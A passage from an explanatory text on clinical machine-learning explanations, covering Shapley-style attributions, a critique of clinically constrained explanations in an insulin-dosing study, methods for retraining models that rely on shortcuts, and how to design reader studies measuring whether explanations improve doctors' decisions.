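This is 52 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 12 for patients with an ordinary X-ray and 58 − 36 − 26 + 16 = 12 for patients with a portable one. The index averages these results over all the orders in which the features could be added, which also gives 12. Pairs that include the scanner get 0. The total is 20 + 10 + 6 + 12 = 48, which is the difference between this patient's score and the lowest possible score.

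The index recovers the terms of the readmission formula because no term involves more than two features. If the formula added 9 points for patients with all three features, the index would assign 3 of those points to each pair. A neural network may contain many interactions among three or more features, so a pair's score can include effects that also depend on other features.

### The insulin study

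*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, published by He, Ying and colleagues in February 2026, gives the full account of a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They studied it on 1,275 patients from one Shanghai hospital and 292 from two others, and its average error was about one unit of insulin. The first hospital has used the system since December 2022. A doctor sees the recommended dose and can click to see the ten most important reasons for it.

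Calculating the index exactly would take far too long for a large model, so He and colleagues estimated it by regression. They made altered copies of a patient's record by replacing some of the features, ran the network on each copy, and looked for contributions that reproduced its doses. In simplified notation, they minimised

L(α) = Σ w(m) × (α·x(m) − y(m))² + Σ λ(k) × Constraint(k)(α)

Here α is the list of contributions from single features and pairs, x(m) records which are present in copy m, and y(m) is the network's dose for that copy. The weight w(m) is largest for copies that keep nearly all the original features or nearly none. The first sum therefore measures how inaccurately the explanation describes the network. (The published formula lacks the square, presumably by mistake.) The second sum adds a penalty whenever the contributions break a clinical rule, and λ(k) sets how much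 each rule matters.

The paper also prints the wrong formula for the Shapley-Taylor index, using the one that Dhamdhere and colleagues give for an older measure, the Shapley interaction index. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the older index gives single features their ordinary Shapley values and that its terms needn't add up to the total. For the readmission patient, the older index would give 26, 16 and 6 for the single features and 12 for the pair, which adds up to 60 because the 12 shared points are counted twice. The estimates came from the regression, so the error may not have affected them, but anyone reproducing the method from the printed formula would get different numbers.

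Three board-certified specialists supplied the rules. They used a standard questionnaire to review explanations, judging whether each feature was relevant and whether its direction and size were right. They then met the engineers, who turned the specialists' objections into penalties and produced new explanations. They repeated this process until the specialists confirmed that the explanations agreed with medical common sense.

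The result was five kinds of constraint. In the table, the last column is an inference about what each one could conceal if the network had learned something medically wrong:

| Constraint | What it discourages in the explanation | What it could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Change in blood glucose | A rise in glucose that lowers the dose, or a fall that raises it | A network that responds to glucose in the wrong direction |
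| Other diabetes drugs | Contributions that conflict with changes in the patient's drugs | A network that misreads a new prescription |
| Prescribed glucose | Emphasis on readings other than the most relevant one for that injection | A network that relies on readings from the wrong time of day |
| Missing content | Large contributions from missing records | A network that treats a missing test as a sign of how ill the patient is |
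| Glucose and insulin together | Combined effects with the wrong sign | A network that cuts the dose again after an earlier cut proved too large |

One patient illustrates the last row. Staff had reduced the insulin dose before lunch from 6 units to 3, and the patient's glucose after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason to give less insulin, which is medically backwards. With the constraint added, it was a reason to give more. The network and its recommended dose did not change.

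### What the specialists thought of the revision

Three endocrinologists, with 8, 10 and 21 years of experience, compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases, half of them from the two other hospitals. They saw the versions in a mixed order and didn't know which was which.

For alignment, the specialists named the three features that should most influence each dose, and the researchers counted how many of these appeared in the explanation's top ten. For correctness, the specialists judged each line of the explanation by majority vote.

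| Measure | Original | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' chosen features found in the top ten | 58.6% | 80.6% |
| Lines with a relevant feature | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Lines that also had the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Lines that also had the right size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

Most of the original features were already relevant, so the biggest gains came from changing their directions and sizes. These large gains show that the method makes explanations agree with medical knowledge, as it was built to do. But the specialists also scored the explanations against medical knowledge, so a high score can't show that the explanation describes the network. The original 58.6 percent might have accurately reflected the network's neglect of things doctors consider important.

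The paper doesn't say whether the three evaluators were the same three specialists who had shaped the constraints. If they were, they might have recognised their own corrections. Even independent evaluators would still have been judging the medical content of the explanations.

### The reader study

He and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people choose doses. Four junior clinicians, with one to three years of experience, and four with more experience worked through the same 40 cases three times. They first chose doses unaided, then with the system's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds, and nobody told them the cases were the same. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

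| Assistance | Average dose error (units) | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant and came mostly from the junior clinicians. The step from 1.01 to 0.89, the part that explanations might have caused, was not significant. He and colleagues still suggest that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, because the recommended dose improved accuracy significantly only when it came with an explanation. But that reasoning compares each form of help with no help, and the direct comparison between the two forms leaves open whether the explanations added anything.

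Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because everyone used the explanations last, after seeing the same patients twice. He et al. list this fixed order as a limitation. Confidence is also a concern, because adding the explanation raised senior clinicians' confidence significantly but improved their accuracy only modestly. If some of a doctor's confidence comes from reading reasons the doctor already believes, that confidence may be just as high when the dose is wrong.

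No group saw the original explanations, so the study can't show that the specialists' revisions improved anyone's decisions. A larger study would need to compare the two versions.

### Faulty explanations

To check that clinicians weren't reassured by the mere presence of an explanation, He and colleagues replaced the real explanations with faulty ones in ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the features. Specialists made sure that none of the faulty explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The recommended doses still came from the system, and the clinicians didn't know about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

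So the clinicians were reading the explanations, and nonsensical ones could put them off. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper combines accuracy and confidence into one "benefit" score for this test. The study's registration, as reproduced in MedPath's *Explainable Insulin Decision-making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management*, lists them as separate primary outcomes. A fall in the combined score could mean worse doses, lower confidence or both, and lower confidence would have been reasonable given nonsensical explanations.

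The faulty explanations also contradicted both the network and medical knowledge. The greater danger with constrained explanations is that they agree with medical knowledge but contradict the network, and the test included no cases like this.

### The scanner under a constraint

The readmission model shows how such a contradiction can arise. Suppose the hospital uses the same regression, and the doctors' rule removes every term that involves the scanner. The software still has to make the contributions add up to 48, because the regression gives unlimited weight to the patient's real record. The best fit is then:

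| Line in the explanation | Original | Scanner forced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier admission | 20 | 23 |
| Poor kidney function | 10 | 13 |
| Both together | 12 | 12 |
| Portable scanner | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 48 |

The scanner's 6 points are still in the total, but the regression has moved 3 of them to the earlier admission and 3 to the kidneys, so three lines are now wrong instead of none. A doctor would probably prefer the new list, and someone who checked the total would find no error.

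A deletion test shows that the new, constrained explanation does not match the model. Removing the scanner lowers the model's score by 6, but the new explanation predicts no change. Removing the earlier admission lowers the score by 32, but the new explanation predicts a drop of 35. The original explanation matched the model's scores for all six altered patients used in the regression, while the new one misses each by 3 or 6 points.

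He and colleagues report no test of this kind for their constrained explanations. They came closest with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among patients and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. Earlier insulin doses mattered a great deal, which broadly agreed with the explanations. They also replaced the regression method with a random forest and saw a similar pattern. But these checks concern overall importance, while most of the constraints concern signs. A feature can be important across all patients even if its contribution for one patient has the wrong sign.

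The study's other comparisons have the same weakness. Under SHAP, insulin dose was not significantly associated with age, and under Integrated Gradients it was not associated with kidney function. He and colleagues treat both results as faults in the explanation methods because they contradict medical knowledge. Both could equally be accurate explanations of a network that makes little use of age or kidney function, and doctors would want to know that before relying on the network.

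After the constraint on prescribed glucose, the share of records in the explanations that came from the prescribed readings rose from 30.9 to 65.4 percent at the first hospital and from 26.0 to 43.5 percent at the others. The network was unchanged, so its use of those readings can't have changed either. At least one version of the explanation therefore misrepresented how much they mattered, and the study doesn't establish which.

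### The case for clinical rules

He and colleagues defend the constraints as encoding established knowledge. The rules come from American, European and Chinese guidelines rather than the panel's personal preferences, so they should hold in other hospitals. The researchers also argue that medically unreasonable explanations confuse doctors and could lead to mistakes.

This is a good defence of the rules as medicine, but a medically correct rule about diabetes can still misdescribe how a network makes its predictions. In the pneumonia project, it was also established knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the researchers had imposed that rule on their neural network's explanations, they would have hidden the fault that led them to reject the network. Doctors would have seen asthma raising the predicted risk while the network continued to lower it.

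A better argument for the constraints, which the paper doesn't make, is that clinical rules could help the software choose between competing explanations. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and software can't estimate so many contributions accurately from a limited number of altered copies. Many different explanations, some of them absurd, may fit those copies almost equally well. He and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that already chooses among them by favouring explanations with few contributions. If the network has mostly learned sensible medicine, adding clinical rules would bring the explanation closer to how the network behaves. The network quite possibly has, because it learned from experts' doses and usually came close to them.

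The team can test this argument by setting aside some altered copies of each patient, fitting both versions of the explanation to the rest, and comparing their predictions with the network's doses for the copies set aside. The rules have removed noise if the constrained version predicts those doses at least as well as the unconstrained one. If it does worse, the rules have probably made the explanation misdescribe the network. The team should make this comparison separately for the lines whose direction changed, because an average over thousands of contributions could hide a few serious errors.

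In a tougher test, the team trains a copy of the network on altered records so that it lowers the insulin dose when glucose rises, then explains the copy with the constraints switched on. An explanation that still shows glucose raising the dose would be useless for finding this dangerous mistake.

### Why approval can't replace these tests

Doctors may approve of an unfaithful explanation even when they can see a measure of its faithfulness. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the explanation matched the model's behaviour. The researchers invented the models and explanations so they could pair good and bad regions with very high and very low scores. They told participants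 that every model was 97 percent accurate.

On chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended on whether the highlighted region made medical sense. The students, who couldn't judge that, tended to rely on the faithfulness score. When the task was to tell male monarch butterflies from females, which only the students had learned to do, the students relied on their knowledge and the doctors tended to rely on the score. This suggests that the difference came from expertise in the task rather than anything peculiar to doctors.

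The doctors had good reason to reject a model when a faithful explanation showed it using the wrong part of the lung. But they were wrong to recommend a model because its explanation highlighted a sensible region when, according to the score, that explanation hardly described the model. The study was small, with one image for each combination, and the statistical evidence for the pattern was stronger for experts than for laypeople. The result is still a serious warning for teams that revise explanations until a panel approves, because the panel may never object to the kind of error revision introduces.

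### When to revise and what to disclose

When experts object to an explanation that misdescribed the model, they have helped find a bug, and the team should correct the explanation. If the explanation was accurate, the team has to change the model itself, because revising only the explanation would hide the evidence of the model's problem.

| Revision | When it is legitimate | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
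| New wording, order or layout | Everything that could affect the reader's decision is still visible | Where to find the full explanation |
| Conditions on counterfactuals | The model itself confirms the new output | The conditions, and how often there was no answer |
| Medical knowledge used to choose altered patients | The model produces the output for each one | How the team chose them |
| Clinical rules that change the contributions | The new version predicts the model's response to fresh changes at least as well as the old one | The rules and their strength, who wrote them, the error of both versions, and every line that changed direction |
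| A clinical rationale written separately | Readers can't mistake it for an account of the model | That it doesn't describe how the model reached its output |

Auditors and doctors need different disclosures. Auditors should be able to see the unconstrained explanation for any patient, because it may be the only sign of a fault. Doctors don't need the value of λ, but they do need to know when a line has changed direction. In the insulin example, the display could state that the original analysis counted the lunchtime readings as a reason for less insulin, contrary to clinical guidance, and advise the doctor to check the dose.

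The hospital can treat the scanner the same way until it has a better model. The display keeps the scanner's 6-point line and adds a note: "This reflects which scanner staff used. It is not a medical reason for higher risk." The doctor can then subtract the 6 points when judging the patient, which would be impossible if the hospital had deleted the line.

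## Retraining the model when its reasons are wrong

When an explanation passes its tests but experts still object to it, the fault is in the model. More training cases with correct answers may not fix it. Suppose the patient who scored 58 did come back to hospital. The model predicted this correctly, so a doctor who can only mark predictions right or wrong has nothing to correct, even though 6 of the points came from the scanner.

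Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning to correct models whose reasons are wrong. It extends active learning, in which software picks unlabelled cases, usually ones the model is unsure about, and asks a person to label them. In their version the person also sees the model's prediction and an explanation of it, and can correct both.

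### CAIPI

The doctor's feedback depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are right. If both are right, the doctor does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the doctor supplies the right answer and can ignore the explanation, which Teso and Kersting assume is wrong too. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the model was right for the wrong reasons. Ordinary active learning would treat this case as a success, but here the doctor marks the features that shouldn't have counted.

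Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, repeats these steps until the model is good enough or the doctor's time runs out:

1. The program picks a case.
2. The model predicts the answer.
3. LIME lists the features that counted towards the prediction.
4. The doctor corrects the answer or marks the features that shouldn't count.
5. For each marked feature, the program adds several copies of the case to the training data. The copies keep the same answer, but the marked feature gets a random value, an alternative value or the value from another case with that answer. The program then retrains the model.

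The copies give the model examples in which the feature changes while the answer stays the same. Suppose half the readmission patients of every kind had portable X-rays, and those patients returned 6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar ones. If the program adds r copies of every record, each with a random scanner entry, the gap shrinks to 6 / (1 + r) points, because the original records still contain the link and the copies only dilute it. The gap would be 3 points with one copy and 1 point with five. A single copy of each record with the opposite scanner entry would remove the gap.

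Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tested this on small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a grey patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the correct label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network classified 48 percent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy per picture raised this to 82 percent, and adding three raised it to 85. Software, rather than an expert, marked every misleading pixel, which a real expert might not manage.

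Explanations can also mislead the expert. Teso and Kersting warn that early in training they can be arbitrarily bad and draw attention to irrelevant details, so it makes sense to hide them for the first few rounds.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

CAIPI changes the data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already found a way to change the training objective instead. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross and colleagues added a term that grows when the network is sensitive to features an expert has ruled out:

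L = −Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [M(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The loss |
| n, k, d, i | Counters for the training cases, the possible answers, the features and the parameters |
| y(n,k) | 1 if k is the right answer for case n, otherwise 0 |
| ŷ(n,k) | The probability the model gives to answer k for case n |
| x(n,d) | The value of feature d in case n |
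| M(n,d) | 1 if the expert says feature d is irrelevant in case n, otherwise 0 (the paper calls this A) |
| ∂/∂x(n,d) | The gradient: how fast the quantity after it changes as that feature changes |
| θᵢ | One of the model's parameters |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Numbers that set how much the second and third terms matter |

The first term is small when the model gives high probabilities to the right answers. The second is small when the outputs hardly respond to the features the expert ruled out. The third is a standard term that keeps the parameters small. Cases the expert hasn't looked at have zeros in M, so they add nothing to the second term.

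The loss penalises wrong reasons but doesn't reward right ones. Ross and colleagues designed it this way because important features can have small gradients, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually tune such settings by checking accuracy on held-out cases, and if those cases contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the answers have almost no effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

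The loss was tested on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit in the training images but not in the test images. The square cut test accuracy from 96 percent to 55 percent. The loss restored the original accuracy by penalising the network for using the square.

### The readmission formula after retraining

For the readmission model, the gradient for the scanner is simply the number of points it adds, which we can call w. Suppose half the patients had portable X-rays, the hospital keeps the other terms fixed, and it measures error by squared differences. It then minimises

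½ (6 − w)² + λw²

and the best value is w = 6 / (1 + 2λ). With λ at 1, the scanner adds 2 points. With λ at 10, it adds about 0.3, and the patient's score falls from 58 to 52.3. As λ grows, the score approaches 52. The Shapley values, with a baseline of zeros, become 26 for the earlier admission, 16 for the kidneys and 0 for the scanner. The flattering note that mentioned only the first two is now accurate, and nobody had to edit it.

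Real retraining also adjusts the other terms. Patients with portable X-rays did return more often, so the model can predict better by recovering those 6 points through other terms. If the scanner is unrelated to every other feature, the starting score rises from 10 to 13. Our patient then scores 55, and people with ordinary X-rays score 3 points higher than before.

The records may also contain a stand-in for the scanner, such as whether staff took the X-ray at the bedside. If this always matches the portable scanner, the model can move all 6 points to it without losing accuracy or incurring any penalty, and the patient's score returns to 58. If it matches for 90 percent of patients, the bedside entry gets 4.8 points and the starting score rises by 0.6. A patient with an earlier admission, healthy kidneys and a bedside X-ray then scores 35.4. At a threshold of 35, that patient still gets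 a call because of how staff took the X-ray. The explanation correctly gives the scanner zero points, and deleting the scanner entry doesn't change the score, so a team that checks only the scanner will think it has solved the problem.

A network penalised for using one feature may switch to another that is also wrong. Ross and colleagues made small images that fitted two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule, but switched to the top-row rule when they penalised it for using the corners. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, penalised a network for using the coloured patches that appear in some photographs of skin lesions. Heatmaps of the corrected network then highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, a shortcut the researchers hadn't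 known about.

Ross and colleagues also used this switching to get several models with similar accuracy and different reasons. They trained a network, penalised whatever it had relied on most, trained another, and repeated the process. An expert can then choose among the models. This helps when nobody has spotted the shortcut yet. Many repair methods need someone to identify it first, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.

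### Sugar beet leaves

The best-known early test on a scientific problem is the plant-disease study by Schramowski and colleagues. They photographed discs of sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The 2,410 images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera does. A network sorted them into healthy and infected with 99 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group. This accuracy was suspiciously high, because only about half the infected samples had visible spots.

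Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network identified infected leaves mainly from the agar, even when spots were visible. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the pattern was real, but it would be useless in a field.

A plant biologist judged from the predictions and heatmaps that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image. They then retrained the network with a version of Ross's loss that penalised Grad-CAM's gradients instead of the gradients for single pixels. Accuracy on images with the original background fell to 95 percent, and the heatmaps moved to the leaf, often to the spots.

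The researchers had no images without the misleading agar, so they painted over the background of the test images in two ways:

| Background of the test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The retrained network did better on both altered sets, which is good evidence that it depended less on the agar. The size of the gain is much less certain. The original network scored 81 percent with one replacement and 50 percent (chance) with the other, so much of its drop in accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar pictures. New leaves on a different gel would have been a better test.

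The method also failed on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none fully stopped that network from using the background. They suggest that in ordinary colour the leaf itself gives too little information for the network to use instead.

### MEDebiaser

More recent systems let doctors make the corrections themselves. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this for images that can show several conditions at once. Networks do badly on the rare conditions and confuse those that often occur together. MEDebiaser shows the doctor heatmaps, starting with the images most likely to be wrong, and the doctor outlines the correct area. The software then retrains the network with a loss that includes the difference between the heatmap and the outline. Unlike Ross's loss, this one also rewards the network when its heatmap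 highlights the correct area.

In one experiment, physicians outlined the relevant areas on 100 chest X-rays, chosen for pleural thickening, a rare label in the dataset. After retraining with these outlines, the network's AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.613 to 0.675. Retraining on the same images without the outlines left it at 0.613, so the gain seems to have come from the outlines. With outlines on 100 randomly chosen images instead, the AUC rose to 0.631.

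The classifier is still weak. Only about 16 percent of the X-rays it flagged for pleural thickening had that label, up from 13 percent. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the result doesn't show that the correction would hold at another hospital. Shi and colleagues also write that the physicians chose the 100 images after reviewing the validation and test sets. If any of those images came from the test set and were not removed from it, the gain is overstated.

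In a separate study, six ear, nose and throat physicians used MEDebiaser on images from inside the ear, each with an engineer who could discuss the results. They worked through three to five rounds and corrected 18 to 49 labels, which took 6 to 19 minutes, excluding retraining. The physicians could see the heatmaps move towards the objects they had outlined. But the loss trains the network to move them this way, so the movement isn't independent evidence of better diagnosis. Shi and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these sessions in their main text, and two of the engineers noticed only minor changes in the performance measures.

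### Steering an AI agent

In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had clinicians correct a readable model. Their system, HACHI, uses a language-model agent to read clinical notes and propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note mentions the patient losing consciousness. The agent answers each question for every patient, fits a logistic regression to the answers, and keeps the questions that predict best. A team then reviews the questions and their weights and changes the agent's instructions, the data or the code before the next round.

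A team of one paediatric emergency clinician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists wanted to predict which children with head injuries had a traumatic brain injury. They started with 400 children who had one and 400 who didn't, and limited the model to five questions.

| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn from the scan the model was meant to help them decide on. Another asked whether the note mentioned a coma score at all. | Removed children who already had scan results, and required questions about the patient instead of the note |
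| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score counted as raising the risk | Required each weight to have the direction that the language model expected on medical grounds |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the patients | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUCs were now 0.93 and 0.80 | Stopped |

The first correction lowered the AUC but was clearly right, because the model had been taking the diagnosis from the notes. Someone comparing only the AUCs would have chosen the model from the first round.

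The rule about directions resembles the constraints in the insulin study, but here it constrained the model itself, so the displayed weights were still the ones the model used. The rule depends on the language model's medical judgement and would have been dangerous if that judgement were wrong.

A second team, with an anaesthesiologist, an analyst and two data scientists, predicted kidney injury after surgery. After the first round, they told the agent to consider the type of operation as well as the patient. After the second, they asked it to give precise definitions with examples and to cover medications. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and then to 0.73. On patients from a later period, it rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and then fell to 0.76, so the second revision didn't improve those predictions. Clearer questions may still help clinicians answer them consistently.

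The results from that later period are the best evidence in the study, because the team could see results on the ordinary test set while deciding what to change. A model built from a single round of brainstorming, with no revisions, scored 0.67 on the same later patients. Feng and colleagues also found that running the agent for longer without new instructions didn't significantly help, which suggests the teams' feedback mattered. Each round of feedback took the teams one to two hours of review. All the data came from one academic medical centre, and the team members had also helped develop or run the study, so another hospital's clinicians might not do as well. Nobody has yet tested the models on patients as they arrive.

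### What retraining costs

The number of corrections a team needs varies widely. In Ross's experiment with two rules, switching the network took about 1,000 marked images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Friedrich and colleagues compared six correction methods and found that Ross's needed a few dozen marked images, while CAIPI's altered copies needed considerably more. CAIPI was also affected more when the experts marked only part of the misleading area, because the altered copies still contained the rest. A shortcut that is always in the same place, like the agar, takes much less work to correct.

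A corrected model will often do worse on familiar data because it has lost a shortcut that works there. In another of Schramowski's experiments, a network recognised horses partly by a text tag in the corner of the photographs. Correcting this reduced its test accuracy from 78 percent to 73. The drop doesn't prove the correction was right, because removing a useful feature would also lower accuracy. To test the correction, the team needs data in which the shortcut no longer works, such as records from a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

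Retraining also depends on the explanation method. If Grad-CAM misdescribes the network, training the network to produce better Grad-CAM heatmaps may improve only the heatmaps. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three methods highlighted the misleading square in the digit images, before and after correction:

| Network | Test accuracy | Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
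| Uncorrected | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Corrected using gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Corrected using Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |

In each case, the method used in training made the network look best. Here the test accuracy shows that the network had stopped relying on the squares, because a network trained without any squares also scored 98.8 percent. The remaining highlights may therefore be errors in the other methods. Accuracy gave no such confirmation for the skin photographs. The highlights on the coloured patches shrank, but none of the six methods improved accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues still count the better explanations as a success, which seems generous because the network may have started relying on the dark corners instead.

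Ross and colleagues used a penalty instead of deleting the marked features, partly because experts can mark features imprecisely. A penalty lets strong evidence in the data outweigh a doubtful correction. Friedrich and colleagues tested the methods with arbitrary corrections, which should have had little effect. CDEP improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 percentage points with arbitrary corrections and 18.2 with correct ones, so its gains barely depended on what the expert said. RBR lost 22.1 points with arbitrary corrections. A team can run the same test before asking doctors for corrections, and reject any method that works equally well with arbitrary ones.

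### Choosing what to correct

The team should first find out whether the explanation is accurate, and then why the pattern is in the data:

| Finding | What to correct | Example | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation fails its tests against the model | The explanation | A heatmap that survives randomising the network | Repeat the tests |
| The explanation is accurate, and the data contain an error, a leak or a gap that the team can repair | The data, then retrain | Notes that already contain the scan result | Accuracy on new patients |
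| The explanation is accurate, and the team can't repair the data | The model, by removing the feature, adding altered copies or using a penalty | Agar behind the leaves | Vary the feature, look for stand-ins, and use a second explanation method |
| The explanation is accurate, but nobody knows whether the pattern is medically real | Nothing yet | A feature that surprises every doctor | Look for the pattern at other hospitals |

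Repairing the data comes before changing the model because a shortcut is often a proxy for useful information that nobody recorded. In a table of patient records, removing a feature is also simpler than penalising it. Penalties are mainly for images and text, where the shortcut isn't a column that can be deleted.

Sometimes a hospital can't wait for a new model. Teso and colleagues describe a method that leaves the model unchanged and applies the experts' edited rules to its output. The method's developers found that it worked as a temporary fix but performed worse when the rules differed too much from what the model had learned. The hospital could use the method to subtract the scanner's 6 points tomorrow, as long as the display shows the subtraction.

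For a lasting repair to the readmission model, the hospital should change the data. It should record whether each patient needs oxygen or a monitor, delete the scanner column, and retrain. Deleting the column alone would make the model underestimate the risk for patients too ill to move, who return more often. After retraining, the hospital should compare predicted and actual returns separately for patients with portable and ordinary X-rays. If the model still underestimates the risk for the portable group, the new entry doesn't fully capture how ill those patients were.

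## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

Suppose the hospital has retrained the readmission model, and the new explanations have passed their tests. The hospital still doesn't know whether the discharging doctors make better decisions with the explanations than without them. To find out, it needs a reader study, an experiment in which people judge similar cases with and without assistance.

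### Separating the explanation from the advice

Some reader studies compare doctors who use an explained AI system with doctors who have no AI. A better result with the system doesn't show that the explanations helped, because doctors can copy a correct answer without reading the reasons. A sound study has at least four groups:

| What the doctor sees | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The patient's record | Shows how well doctors do without AI |
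| The record and the AI's advice | Compared with the record alone, shows what the advice adds |
| The record, the advice and the explanation | Compared with the advice alone, shows what the explanation adds |
| The record, the advice and a faulty explanation | Compared with the real explanation, shows whether doctors use its content or just like having one |

A team testing a revised explanation also needs a group that sees the old one, which the insulin study lacked.

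The test has to include some wrong advice from the AI, which is hard to identify with a risk score. If a patient who scores 26 returns to hospital, that doesn't prove the score wrong, since about a quarter of such patients are expected to return. The hospital can plant errors instead. Under the original formula, a patient with an earlier admission, poor kidney function and an ordinary X-ray scores 52. If the kidneys are wrongly recorded as healthy, the score drops to 30 and the patient is left off the telephone list. A doctor can't spot the mistake from the score alone, but an explanation that lists points for the earlier admission and none for the kidneys gives a doctor who has read the blood tests a chance to notice it.

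The team should report doctors' accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong, because an average can hide serious harm. Suppose the AI is right in 80 percent of cases. Doctors who see only the advice decide correctly in 90 percent of the cases where it is right and 50 percent of those where it is wrong. For doctors who also see an explanation, the figures are 95 and 30 percent. Both groups average 82 percent, but the explanation has made doctors much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

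Measuring that harm takes many judgments. If 20 doctors in each group each judge ten cases with wrong advice, and about half their answers are right, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 judgments per group. Both figures are optimistic, because they treat one doctor's judgments as unrelated to each other. The hospital can't fix this by making most of the advice wrong, since doctors would notice and stop following it.

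The same doctors can take part in more than one group, which requires fewer of them, but they may remember cases or improve with practice. In *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2025), half the clinicians read brain scans with AI and half without it, then swapped after four weeks. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* (2026) left three weeks between readings and put the cases in random order. A long gap helps people forget the cases, but only swapping balances the effect of practice between readings with and without AI. The insulin study had a gap but did not swap its groups.

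### Overreliance and underreliance

If doctors write down a judgment before they see the advice, the team can tell what the advice changed. For a yes-or-no decision, the informative cases are those where the doctor and the AI disagree at first:

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor resisted a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
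| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

Overreliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A study has to measure both, because a doctor who ignores the AI completely will never overrely on it. The study should also report how accurate the AI was on its own. If doctors with AI do worse than the AI alone, they are rejecting more good advice than bad.

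### Why satisfaction and trust can't replace accuracy

Ratings are much easier to collect than measurements of accuracy. But a rise in average trust could be good or bad, because a good explanation should raise trust when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong. Ratings also respond to factors unrelated to the quality of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried that label.

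The experiment with shifted heatmaps showed that people's sense of having understood is also unreliable. The kind of explanation clinicians say they prefer is not necessarily the one that helps them most.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) shows how far ratings and accuracy can diverge. The system it tests, AICare, predicts dialysis patients' risk of death and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. It displays how the risk has changed over time and which features mattered, and a language model writes a summary. Sixteen clinicians judged five cases with AICare and five from plain records, some using AICare first and others last.

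With AICare, the clinicians' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and their workload score fell from 47 to 42 out of 100. Both changes were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, who gave 29 right answers out of 40 (72.5 percent) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5 percent) without it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.619). The three junior clinicians in this group did slightly worse with AICare, with 9 right answers out of 15 instead of 11.

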